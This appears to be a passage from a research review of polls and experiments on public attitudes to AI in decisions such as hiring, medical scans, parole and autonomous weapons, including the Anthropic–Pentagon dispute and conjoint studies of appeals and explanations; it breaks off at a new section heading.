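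The poll is better evidence about how many people would refuse AI. The 14 per cent who wanted only a human are far fewer than the 45 to 54 per cent who wanted no AI in the decisions that Rutgers asked about. The promise of proven accuracy, the attractive middle option and the difference between reading a scan and choosing which patient goes first may each explain part of the gap. In the same poll, 45 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in health care. Since 81 per cent wanted AI to help read the scan, at least 26 per cent of adults held both views (45 + 81 − 100). Willingness to have AI involved also rose with income. In households earning under $50,000, 20 per cent wanted only a human, compared with 8 per cent in households above $200,000.

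### Why people accept AI in some decisions and refuse it in others

The usual explanation is that people want a human to decide when the stakes are high, and the Swiss results fit it fairly well. Acceptance of AI was lowest for releasing prisoners, stopping therapy and hiring, and highest for spotting fake news and setting insurance premiums. On the four-point scale, where lower scores mean greater acceptance of AI, the 2023 mean was 2.58 for insurance premiums and 2.81 for loans, compared with an average of 2.86. In the United States, fewer people would accept AI's help with parole than with hiring.

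Hiring does not fit the pattern of people accepting AI less when the stakes are higher. Swiss respondents accepted AI less for choosing whom to interview than for diagnosing patients, though a missed interview rarely does as much damage as a missed cancer. Stakes are even less able to explain the answers to another Quinnipiac University Poll question. Eighty per cent of Americans would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program, as their direct supervisor, assigned their tasks and set their schedule, though a badly planned shift does little harm. People may have been thinking about working under a machine for years, which is a much more serious matter, but then "stakes" has to include a person's standing at work as well as the harm a wrong decision could do.

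**Subjectivity** better explains attitudes to AI in hiring. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied less on algorithms for tasks they saw as matters of judgment than for tasks with an objective answer. Two recruiters can disagree about a CV indefinitely, because there is no right answer to check against as there is with a diagnosis. Similarly, Gallup found that fewer Americans than before say AI does worse than people at driving or at giving financial or medical advice, but that opinion of its hiring recommendations has hardly changed.

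But spotting fake news takes a lot of judgment, and it was among the decisions that Swiss respondents were most willing to leave to AI. They may have imagined obvious forgeries, or what matters may be whether the decision passes judgment on a person. A moderation system assesses a post, while a recruiter or a parole board assesses somebody's merits. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research in which patients resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would neglect what was unique about them. The second explanation fits both fake news and hiring. It fits insurance premiums less well, since insurers set those for individuals too, unless people have grown used to having a formula price their claims history.

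Attitudes to AI in insurance also depend heavily on the task. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), only 23 per cent of respondents said they would be comfortable with an AI tool screening health insurance claims, fewer than for loan applications (27 per cent) or job applications (30 per cent). Using AI to screen claims, which could leave someone's operation uncovered, is different from using it to adjust the price of liability cover.

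**Reversibility** is the hardest of the proposed reasons to test, because the decisions that are difficult to undo are mostly the ones with high stakes. A platform can restore a deleted post and an insurer can refund a premium, but a parole board cannot undo a crime committed by someone it released. The opposite error is partly reversible, because the board can later release someone it wrongly kept in prison. Hiring is evidence against reversibility as an explanation, as well as against stakes, because a rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere.

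A small survey about cars points the same way. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) asked 126 drivers, nearly all of them in Germany, how much independence an AI agent in a car should have for various functions. For most functions, the average answer fell between letting the car only suggest an action and letting it act once the driver approves. Overtaking, where a mistake can be fatal, ranked in the middle. If people sorted tasks mainly by danger or reversibility, it should have ranked near the bottom. The respondents' average age was 31, so they do not represent drivers in general, and their answers varied a lot.

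People keep some tasks for reasons that have little to do with error. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 Americans who had already used AI about handing 45 everyday tasks to an AI agent. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional tasks. They wanted less automation where they feared losing the fulfilment of doing the task themselves. Privacy worries did not predict their answers after the researchers accounted for other factors. Each person rated only nine tasks, so each task received about 58 ratings, too few to rank individual tasks with confidence.

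Many of these respondents said in their own words that an agent could do most of the work if they kept oversight or the final say. In a YouGov survey, 68 per cent of Americans went further, saying they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without reviewing each action. That was more than the 63 per cent who would never trust it with political decisions. Taken literally, this condition would make agents much less useful, since approving every step of a hotel booking might take as much effort as booking the hotel oneself. Respondents who had never used an agent probably weren't thinking of such a case.

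On this evidence, stakes matter but can't be the whole explanation, and the idea that people resist having a machine judge a person deserves more attention than it gets. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion because it covers only seven Swiss decisions and a handful of American ones, in which the effects of stakes, subjectivity and reversibility are hard to separate. A proper test would keep the decision the same and change one feature, for instance by describing a hiring process once with a chance to reapply and once without. Decisions about whom to kill in war combine all three features in an extreme form, and pollsters usually ask about those decisions separately.

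### Countries beyond Europe and the United States

It is unclear how widely these findings apply across countries, because the large international surveys mostly ask about other things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from the university's institute for human-centred AI, draws on surveys covering more than 30 countries, including the Ipsos AI Monitor and a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Its chapter on public opinion groups the international results under general sentiment, jobs, and trust in institutions. It is hard to infer from these results who people think should make a decision. An Indian or Brazilian respondent who is excited about AI may want a human to approve loans as much as a Swiss respondent does, or may prefer software because the local loan officer takes bribes.

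Baumann and colleagues warn that acceptance of AI varies too much between countries to generalise from Switzerland. Their own data support this, since even within Switzerland, the French- and German-speaking regions differed by 25 points on whether to keep AI out of a decision about therapy.

### A human at no extra cost

Nearly all of these surveys ask people whether they want a human involved without mentioning the drawbacks. Swiss respondents chose among the four options without learning how often each one goes wrong, how long it takes or who pays for it, so their answers can't show how many would still want a human involved if they knew this.

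The omission can bias the results in either direction. Adding a human to an automated decision takes somebody's time, which people who ask for it may overlook. Removing AI can let through mistakes that its advice would have caught, but people who answer "human only" in a survey don't bear the consequences. The Quinnipiac question about scans is a partial exception, because it told respondents that the AI tool was more accurate. The 14 per cent who still wanted only a human accepted a worse reading to keep AI out, at least in their answers. The 81 per cent who chose "both" gave up nothing, because the question attached no extra bill or longer wait to that answer.

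Some evidence suggests that cost would affect people's answers if surveys included it. In the study by Wheeler and colleagues, people who expected to save money by automating a task also wanted more of it automated. The causation may run the other way, since people who like automation are probably quicker to believe it will save them money. The savings were also on chores such as booking a trip, and a patient who would let an agent find her a cheaper flight might still wait a month for a doctor to look at her scan rather than have an AI read it.

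## Polls and experiments on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human input. One existing example, the Israeli Harpy, is a flying munition that searches for enemy radar and dives into it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) points out that the Harpy's operators can no longer override it once it finds a target that fits its program. Campaigners commissioned polls on autonomous weapons years before chatbots made AI a routine subject for pollsters, partly because they thought public opposition might carry legal weight.

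### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted states to require such control over every individual attack. Control is not "meaningful" in this sense if a soldier presses a button whenever a prompt appears on a screen.

According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the phrase has come to require that the person be able to understand the system's behaviour as it happens, intervene if it malfunctions, and answer for the outcome. This is much stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because an officer who approves eighty targets an hour is in the loop but can hardly have understood all eighty.

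A human operator may also trust the machine more than he should. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely too heavily on its advice, while those who knew least were slightly inclined to reject it.

### The campaigners' polls

The legal argument for polling rests on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that makes the "dictates of public conscience" count where no treaty covers a case. The Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* cited the clause against autonomous weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans to find out whether the public was as appalled as the campaigners claimed. According to openDemocracy, 55 per cent opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per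 cent strongly, and 53 per cent supported the new campaign for a ban. Carpenter (2013) also reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. That result has long been repeated in the debate, but an ordinary sample of 1,000 Americans would contain only about five people on active duty.

The market research company Ipsos later asked the same question in three international polls. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned at least the second and third. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike current drones, with which humans select and attack the targets. Ipsos then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

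In January 2017, 56 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose ...* (2019) found 61 per cent opposed, 22 per cent in favour and 17 per cent unsure in late 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found 61 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour among 20,505 adults in 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that 75 per cent of those with a firm opinion in the same poll were opposed.

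Opposition to autonomous weapons may have fallen slightly between 2018 and 2020, even though the polls show it as stable. The 2018 poll stopped at age 64, while the 2020 poll included people up to 74, and older people were more likely to oppose the weapons (69 per cent of those aged 50 to 74, compared with 54 per cent of those under 35). If a tenth of the 2020 sample was over 64, and that group was ten points more opposed than everyone else, the higher age limit alone would have raised measured opposition by one point.

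The international average also gives India about as much weight as Hungary. In the latest poll, India was the only country polled where a majority, 56 per cent, supported autonomous weapons. Ipsos warns that its samples in India, China and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. In 2018, Americans were less opposed than people in most other countries polled, with 52 per cent against and 24 per cent in favour.

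The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited the 2018 poll when it called for a treaty, and said that humanity's security depends on "retaining meaningful human control over the use of force". Ipsos had not used that phrase or asked how much control would be enough. Its respondents rejected weapons with no human involvement in the attack, so their answers do not show what they would think of the officer with eighty targets an hour. A YouGov poll in ten European countries is better evidence of support for a treaty, because YouGov asked about one. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that almost three in four respondents wanted their governments to work for a ban.

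### Horowitz's experiment and the moral reply

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that a question asked without context could measure how firm this opposition was. In 2016 he repeated a version of Carpenter's question with a convenience sample of Americans. In the baseline group, which read no arguments for the weapons, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent favoured them and 15 per cent were unsure. Other groups read scenarios that varied the weapons' usefulness. Some read that the weapons would protect US troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and some that they were no more effective.

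Support for autonomous weapons was significantly higher when the weapons seemed more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) concluded from this that opposition depends on context, and that it was therefore too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

The fullest reply came from Carpenter, a scholar of such campaigns rather than a campaigner. Writing on the politics blog Duck of Minerva (2016), she objected that Horowitz had tested only the advantages of the weapons, since no group in his experiment read about robots killing civilians or turning on their own side. She also argued that he had measured the wrong thing. Some people will tell a pollster they support torture if the question assumes that it would stop a bomb, but this shows that they can be persuaded to set aside a moral objection, not that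 they have none. A conscience is supposed to restrain people when the forbidden thing would be useful, so on this view the relevant figure is the baseline.

Carpenter added that 50 per cent remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. This is more than the 48 per cent who were opposed at baseline, so the two figures probably come from different questions and cannot be compared to measure how far opposition fell.

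Horowitz replied that he had left out a scenario with inferior weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people disliked autonomous weapons, and he expected such a scenario to increase the dislike. He also pointed out that answers to an unprompted question mix views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a pacifist would oppose a tank whether or not it was autonomous. His strongest point was that few people have thought about these weapons, and that if a government ever wants to use them, it will tell the public that they save soldiers' lives.

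The disagreement is partly about what "conscience" means, which no survey can settle. But Carpenter's argument has a testable implication, which is that if the objection is moral and does not depend on results, a good share of people should keep to it even when the machine does better. Campaigners often put the objection in this form. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes their warning that remote weapons reduce people "to data points", which would be just as true of a weapon that never missed.

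### When the machine kills fewer civilians

*Algorithmic Aversion?* comes close to such a test. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a United Nations-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp with either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or a drone whose computer program chose it. The researchers varied what respondents read about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, and asked which drone they preferred.

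| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about which drone was riskier | 7 |
| The same for both drones | about 13 |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | about 61 |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66 |

The article reports only the 7 per cent share. The other shares are approximate and calculated from its odds ratios. A share of 7 per cent means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. Telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.01, to 0.15, or a share of 13 per cent (0.15/1.15). A modest advantage for the autonomous drone then multiplied the odds by 10.24, which raised the share to 61 per cent. The final increase, to 66 per cent, is too small to distinguish from chance.

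Many people evidently assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300, respondents put its risk of misidentifying targets at about 55 per cent on average, compared with about 37 per cent for the piloted drone. People had other objections too, since about 87 per cent still chose the human pilot when the risks were equal. But they had to pick one, so even a slight preference for a human would have led them to that choice. Roughly half of the sample switched to the autonomous drone when it posed modestly less danger to civilians.

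About a third still chose the human pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. These people are the most likely to have a moral objection that does not depend on results, though some may not have believed the figures. The Ipsos polls suggest a group of similar size. In 2018, 52 per cent of American respondents opposed autonomous weapons, and 70 per cent of those opponents said, choosing from a list, that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about 36 per cent of all American respondents. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions and samples differ, but both results suggest that a substantial minority would refuse the weapons however well they worked.

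Accountability affected respondents' choices less than the campaigners' arguments would suggest. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not significantly change their choice when the risks were equal. Yet in another sample, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone.

The results do not seem limited to Americans or to strikes on insurgents. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China found that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, suggest that opposition to a new weapon may reflect uncertainty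 about whether it works as much as moral qualms. The drone experiments fit that explanation better than the idea that people firmly reject such weapons on moral grounds.

### Opinion in 2026

Jungherr and colleagues had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". That system had the lowest rating in every country. Even so, its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on this scale it is 4.)

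In 2018 Ipsos found that majorities opposed autonomous weapons in all seven of these countries that it surveyed, including China, Germany and the United States. Opinion may have softened since, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine, but the two surveys differ too much to establish a trend. The later one used the word "defence", which makes a weapon sound more acceptable, and it asked what was appropriate. People may call something appropriate that they would hesitate to support. Its results are also averages, which don't show how many people gave the lowest score.

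In the 2026 survey, respondents who agreed, for example, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control were no less favourable to the six uses taken together, but they were less favourable to the fully autonomous system. Even for that system, believing that AI benefits society predicted people's ratings about four times as strongly as holding such views did.

The six uses are less clearly separated than the researchers' labels suggest. The lethal use that they label "human-in-the-loop" is an AI system that suggests options for attack, but its description does not say that a human must approve one, so respondents had to infer the human's role.

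A public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense drew new attention to the subject. In a memo of 9 January, the department insisted on using commercial AI for any lawful purpose, regardless of the maker's policies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). Anthropic, whose contract was worth up to $200 million, wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department set a deadline of 27 February, according to Hindustan Times' *Tech giant Anthropic vs Pentagon over how much AI can be used*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either point. The department denied wanting to use AI for either purpose,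 according to a journalist's newsletter, *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (2026).

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Atlantic Council, *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI*). A federal judge, Rita Lin, has since ruled in Anthropic's favour and called the government's conduct retaliation (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*). By September, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had still moved from Anthropic to other providers (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

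Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons differs from that of the campaigners. In its statement, the company accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objects that present AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. Better systems would weaken that objection, just as better drones won over about half of the respondents in the 2022 experiment, but they would not address the objection of campaigners who think that machines should not kill.

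The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about military AI between 19 and 23 March, three weeks after the deadline. Fifty-one per cent of adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20 per cent, while Republicans supported it by 56 to 27 per cent, so some respondents may have been judging the administration as much as the technology. Adults born in 1997 or later opposed it by 69 to 24 per cent.

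These figures do not measure public opinion on the dispute itself. Quinnipiac did not say whether a human would approve the targets, and Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons with no human involved. When Quinnipiac asked about military surveillance, which the public favoured by 45 to 44 per cent, it did not say that the people under surveillance would be Americans. The Atlantic Council connects the dispute with a 2025 Gallup finding that 60 per cent of Americans distrust AI somewhat or fully, but people can distrust AI and still want the army to decide how to use it.

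### What governments have agreed to

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, but senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. A commander might satisfy the directive by judging carefully when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Because the directive is departmental policy, the department can change it. The EU's AI Act contains no equivalent and, as Constantin notes, excludes defence entirely.

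States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and in a formal group of governmental experts since 2016. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there was none as of early October 2026. The group must work out elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the convention's review conference, due in November. In practice, the consensus rule lets a few unwilling states hold up the rest. The chair's 2025 draft referred to human judgement and control appropriate to the context, which combines wording from both sides but does not specify how much control a given attack would need.

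In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower question than autonomous weapons in general. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also does not rule out using AI for early warning or to advise a leader who has minutes to decide, where automation bias could matter a great deal.

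The Ipsos and YouGov results can fairly be read as public support for a treaty banning weapons that attack without human intervention. Directive 3000.09 does less, because it permits such weapons after review. The nuclear statement would probably be very popular, but none of these pollsters asked about nuclear weapons. The drone experiments suggest that many people would accept a weaker rule if autonomous weapons proved safer for civilians, and a treaty ban would then forbid weapons they had come to support. The 51 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll may want stricter limits than any of these texts offers. If their answer is taken literally, they object to AI choosing military targets even when an officer has to approve each one.

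## Choice experiments: human involvement against accuracy and appeal

The 2022 drone experiment made people choose between keeping a human decision-maker and saving civilian lives, and about half of them gave up the human decision-maker. But it offered only two kinds of drone, and everyday decisions can be arranged in many more ways, with or without an appeal. To measure how much each arrangement matters to the people affected, researchers have to vary all of them at once, along with the system's error rate, as conjoint experiments do.

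### How a conjoint experiment works

In a choice experiment, researchers first break down what they are studying into features and decide which values each can take. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, described hiring systems by six features. The AI could decide alone, screen applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or make suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The other four features were available or not: a meaningful explanation of the decision, an option to ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

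A computer then makes up two hiring systems by picking a random value for every feature of each. The respondent sees them side by side in a table and says which one she would rather have evaluate her. She can't reject both. In this experiment she makes eight such choices, each between a new pair. With two systems per choice, the 1,919 job seekers gave verdicts on 30,704 systems.

Because the values vary at random, the researchers can read a feature's effect from how often respondents chose the systems that had it. Respondents chose 60.4 per cent of the systems in which the AI suggested and a human decided, but only 32.0 per cent of those in which the AI decided alone:

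0.604 − 0.320 = 0.284

This difference is an **average marginal component effect**, the mean change in the chance of being chosen when one value of a feature replaces another. The mean covers all respondents and all the combinations of other features they saw. The published figure is 0.287 because the researchers estimated all the effects together in a regression, which corrects for small chance imbalances between the features.

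An effect of this size does not show that a majority wants a human to decide. Suppose 60 out of 100 applicants slightly prefer software, choosing AI-only systems 55 per cent of the time and human-decided ones 45 per cent. The other 40 strongly prefer a human, choosing human-decided systems 90 per cent of the time and AI-only ones 10 per cent. The average effect is then 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.80 = +0.26, though most applicants prefer the software. In the actual experiment, the majority probably did lean the same way as the average, since 77 per cent of respondents chose systems with a human at a higher rate than AI-only ones. This measure is noisy because each person made only eight choices. Even if everybody had the same preference, chance would put roughly one person in six on the other side.

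The effect also doesn't measure how much accuracy applicants would give up for a human decision. If the error rates had ranged from 10 to 50 per cent, accuracy would probably have had a larger effect, and the human decision would have seemed less important by comparison. Equal average effects also don't mean that every applicant would trade one feature for the other.

### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the respondents are not a random sample of Americans looking for work. However, three-quarters of them reported that an AI system had evaluated them before.

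| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | +0.285 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Most of the surveys on particular decisions let respondents ask for a human without giving anything up. These job seekers could see what the AI-only system offered in return, and having a human decide still affected their choices as much as the largest gain in accuracy they were shown.

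The two arrangements with a human have similar effects, but they would treat a rejected applicant very differently. The recruiter can look at every application if the AI only makes suggestions, but if it screens first, she never sees the people it rejects. By Baum and Laux's test, she is then out of the loop for rejections at the screening stage, which are the ones an applicant has most reason to fear. Yet the effect of this arrangement was about 90 per cent as large as that of the other (0.257/0.287). Perhaps applicants like a human to be in charge of the process even when that human never sees their application. Or they may not have thought about what "AI screens applicants first" would mean for them. The average payment of £0.84, at about £10.22 an hour, implies that the whole questionnaire took around five minutes, which left little time to consider this.

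The effects of the appeal and the opt-out sum to 0.285. If the effects are additive, an AI-only system that offered both would do about as well as a human-decided system that offered neither. This would be a cheaper way for an employer to meet the demand for a human, because a person would read only the applications of those who ask. The saving depends on few people asking, however, and the experiment gave applicants no reason not to ask. The effects are also not quite additive, since an appeal counted for 0.025 more when a human was already involved, although this difference was no longer distinguishable from chance in an alternative statistical model.

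The bias audit came last, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. An audit can reveal a pattern of bias across many applications, but it doesn't let an applicant challenge her own rejection.

### A more accurate machine against a less accurate human

Take an AI-only system that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. Its rival lets a human decide on the AI's suggestions but wrongly rejects 30 per cent. Everything else about them is the same. Two identical systems would each win half the time. The human decision adds 0.287 to the second system's chance and the extra errors take away 0.285, so respondents would choose it with a probability of

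0.500 + 0.287 − 0.285 = 0.502

The applicants would split evenly between the two systems, even though the human-decided system rejects 300 of every 1,000 qualified people and the AI-only system rejects 100.

Adding one feature to either system would produce a clear preference. Wang and colleagues print a sample task with the same pair, except that the human-decided system also explains its decisions. That should raise its share to 63 per cent (0.502 + 0.128). If the AI-only system offered an appeal and the human-decided one did not, the latter's share would drop to about 35 per cent (0.502 − 0.156).

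These sums work only for systems that are fairly evenly matched. Adding up every advantage in the table would give the best possible system a 155 per cent chance of beating the worst. The researchers therefore repeated their main tests with a logit model, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 100 per cent.

### Error correction and procedural justice

The most obvious reason to want an appeal is that it can correct a mistake. On this **error-correction** account, people value a procedure because it gives them control over the result, as the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975.

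Later research on **procedural justice**, which studies how fair people find the way a decision is made, as distinct from its result, offers a different account. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also take a procedure as a sign of their standing, so someone who gets a hearing learns that the institution takes her seriously. In a 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, people judged a process fairer when they could state their views, even too late to change the decision. On this account, an appeal has some value for its own sake.

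The two accounts make different predictions about systems with higher error rates. If an appeal is there to correct errors, it should be worth roughly three times as much when there are three times as many of them. An appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 0.150 at an error rate of 10 per cent, so in the crudest version of the theory it should have added 0.45 at 30 per cent, but its effect hardly changed. Respondents did take error rates into account, choosing 64 per cent of the systems with the lowest rate and 36 per cent of those with the highest.

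A study that is too small can miss a real change, so Wang and colleagues used an **equivalence test**. Before looking at the data, they set 0.05 in either direction as the largest change they would regard as negligible. They then checked whether the 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, lay entirely within those limits.

| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10 to 30 per cent | 90 per cent interval | Within ±0.05? |
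|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to +0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to +0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to +0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to +0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a limit of 0.03. The original limit is generous for the bias audit, because the audit's whole effect is only 0.068 and the data are consistent with an increase of 0.032, nearly half of that.

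The appeal results are strong evidence that applicants do not value an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it might correct. They are weaker evidence that applicants value it as a mark of respect, because the experiment did not measure feelings of respect or standing. Wang and colleagues cannot exclude two other explanations. Applicants may doubt that a re-review would work in a system that makes many mistakes, and this doubt could cancel out the greater need for one. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than stated.

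Respondents may also have valued appeals out of self-interest. A rejected applicant can appeal even if the rejection was correct, and a second review gives a weak candidate another chance at the job. The value of that chance depends on how often the system rejects applicants, which respondents were not shown. This motive differs from wanting errors corrected or wanting respect, but it would produce the same flat result.

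### The exception for human involvement

Human involvement was the only feature to fail the equivalence test. Its effect was 0.285 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. If people valued human involvement because it corrects errors, its effect should rise with the error rate. It fell instead, but only at the highest error rate, and the logit model does not confirm the fall, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that a human matters less when the system performs badly. Even 0.239 is well above the average effect of an appeal.

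This test probably could not reveal much about human involvement in any case. The stated error rate described the hiring system as a whole, so a careful reader would assume that it already accounted for any mistakes the human had caught. On that reading, a human-decided system with 30 per cent errors wrongly rejects as many qualified people as an AI-only system with 30 per cent, so applicants who preferred it must have wanted something other than better odds, such as a person who could consider unusual circumstances or explain the decision afterwards. Less careful readers may have taken the rate as the software's own and expected the human to improve on it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two groups, who wanted the human for different reasons.

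### Choosing who decides about other people

The preference for a human was much weaker when respondents judged decisions about others. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed 9,030 US adults from an online volunteer panel in mid-2022. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers, either for releasing defendants before trial or for deciding on bank loans. About a third compared a human with an algorithm every time, while the rest compared two humans or two algorithms.

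Each decision-maker came with three performance figures. For decisions about defendants, these were the share who committed a crime after a mistaken release, the share of low-risk white defendants wrongly held in jail, and the corresponding share for minority defendants. The figures for humans and algorithms came from the same ranges, so neither had an advantage on average.

Respondents chose the human judge over an algorithm about 54 per cent of the time, and the human bank manager about 52 per cent of the time. The estimates from the hiring experiment imply that respondents would choose a human-decided system over an otherwise identical AI-only one about 79 per cent of the time (0.500 + 0.287). Better performance could easily outweigh the preference for a judge. Bansak and Paulson estimate that a majority would choose an algorithm if the crime rate under it were at least 8 percentage points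 lower than under an otherwise identical judge.

The averages hide disagreement among respondents. In the version about defendants, 40 per cent of those who compared humans with algorithms believed that real judges are both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the judge 63 per cent of the time. About 33 per cent believed algorithms are better on both counts, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. These results fit error correction better than the hiring results do, because people seem to have wanted whichever decision-maker they expected to make fewer mistakes, and not to have fully believed the figures they were shown. But the questions about beliefs came after the ten comparisons, so some people may have adjusted their beliefs to match their choices. Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points, compared with 4.5 points among Democrats.

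The same experiment shows that people can give a goal less weight when they have to trade it off against others. When Bansak and Paulson asked directly about decisions on defendants, 26 per cent named equal rates of wrongful detention across racial groups as the top priority, and 20 per cent named a low overall rate. In the comparisons, removing a racial gap of 20 percentage points counted for about as much as lowering both groups' rates by 3 points. Respondents had to work out the gap themselves, which may have reduced its influence. But *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that support for algorithms that reduce unequal impacts on different groups fell sharply as those algorithms became less accurate than the alternative.

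### Explanations against accuracy

Demand for explanations also depends on whether people have to give up accuracy to get them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies on interpretability, which means that people can know and understand how an AI system reaches its decision. In one study, 261 Americans rated how important interpretability was for systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent accurate. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average stayed above 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 even for the most accurate system. On its own, this result would suggest that people want explanations largely regardless of accuracy.

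In two other studies, respondents moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and its opposite. On average they preferred accuracy, both in a sample of 112 people and in one of 1,344 that matched the US population on gender, age and race. When people rated explanations without weighing them against accuracy, they found them more important at higher stakes, but with the slider, higher stakes made people more willing to give explanations up. The two findings are compatible if higher stakes make people want both, but especially accuracy, more.

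The slider probably exaggerates the preference for accuracy. A system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are, so hardly anyone would choose that end of the scale. Opinions also differed widely. In the larger sample, the average answer was less than a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explanations.

In the hiring experiment, providing an explanation raised a system's chance of being chosen by 0.128, less than half the effect of cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent. But each percentage point of error changed that chance by only about 0.014, so an explanation would probably have a larger effect than a 5-point cut in wrongful rejections. Preferences may also depend on what is being decided. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries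 that favoured accuracy in health care but valued explanations at least as highly in two other settings.

### A supervisor who made no difference

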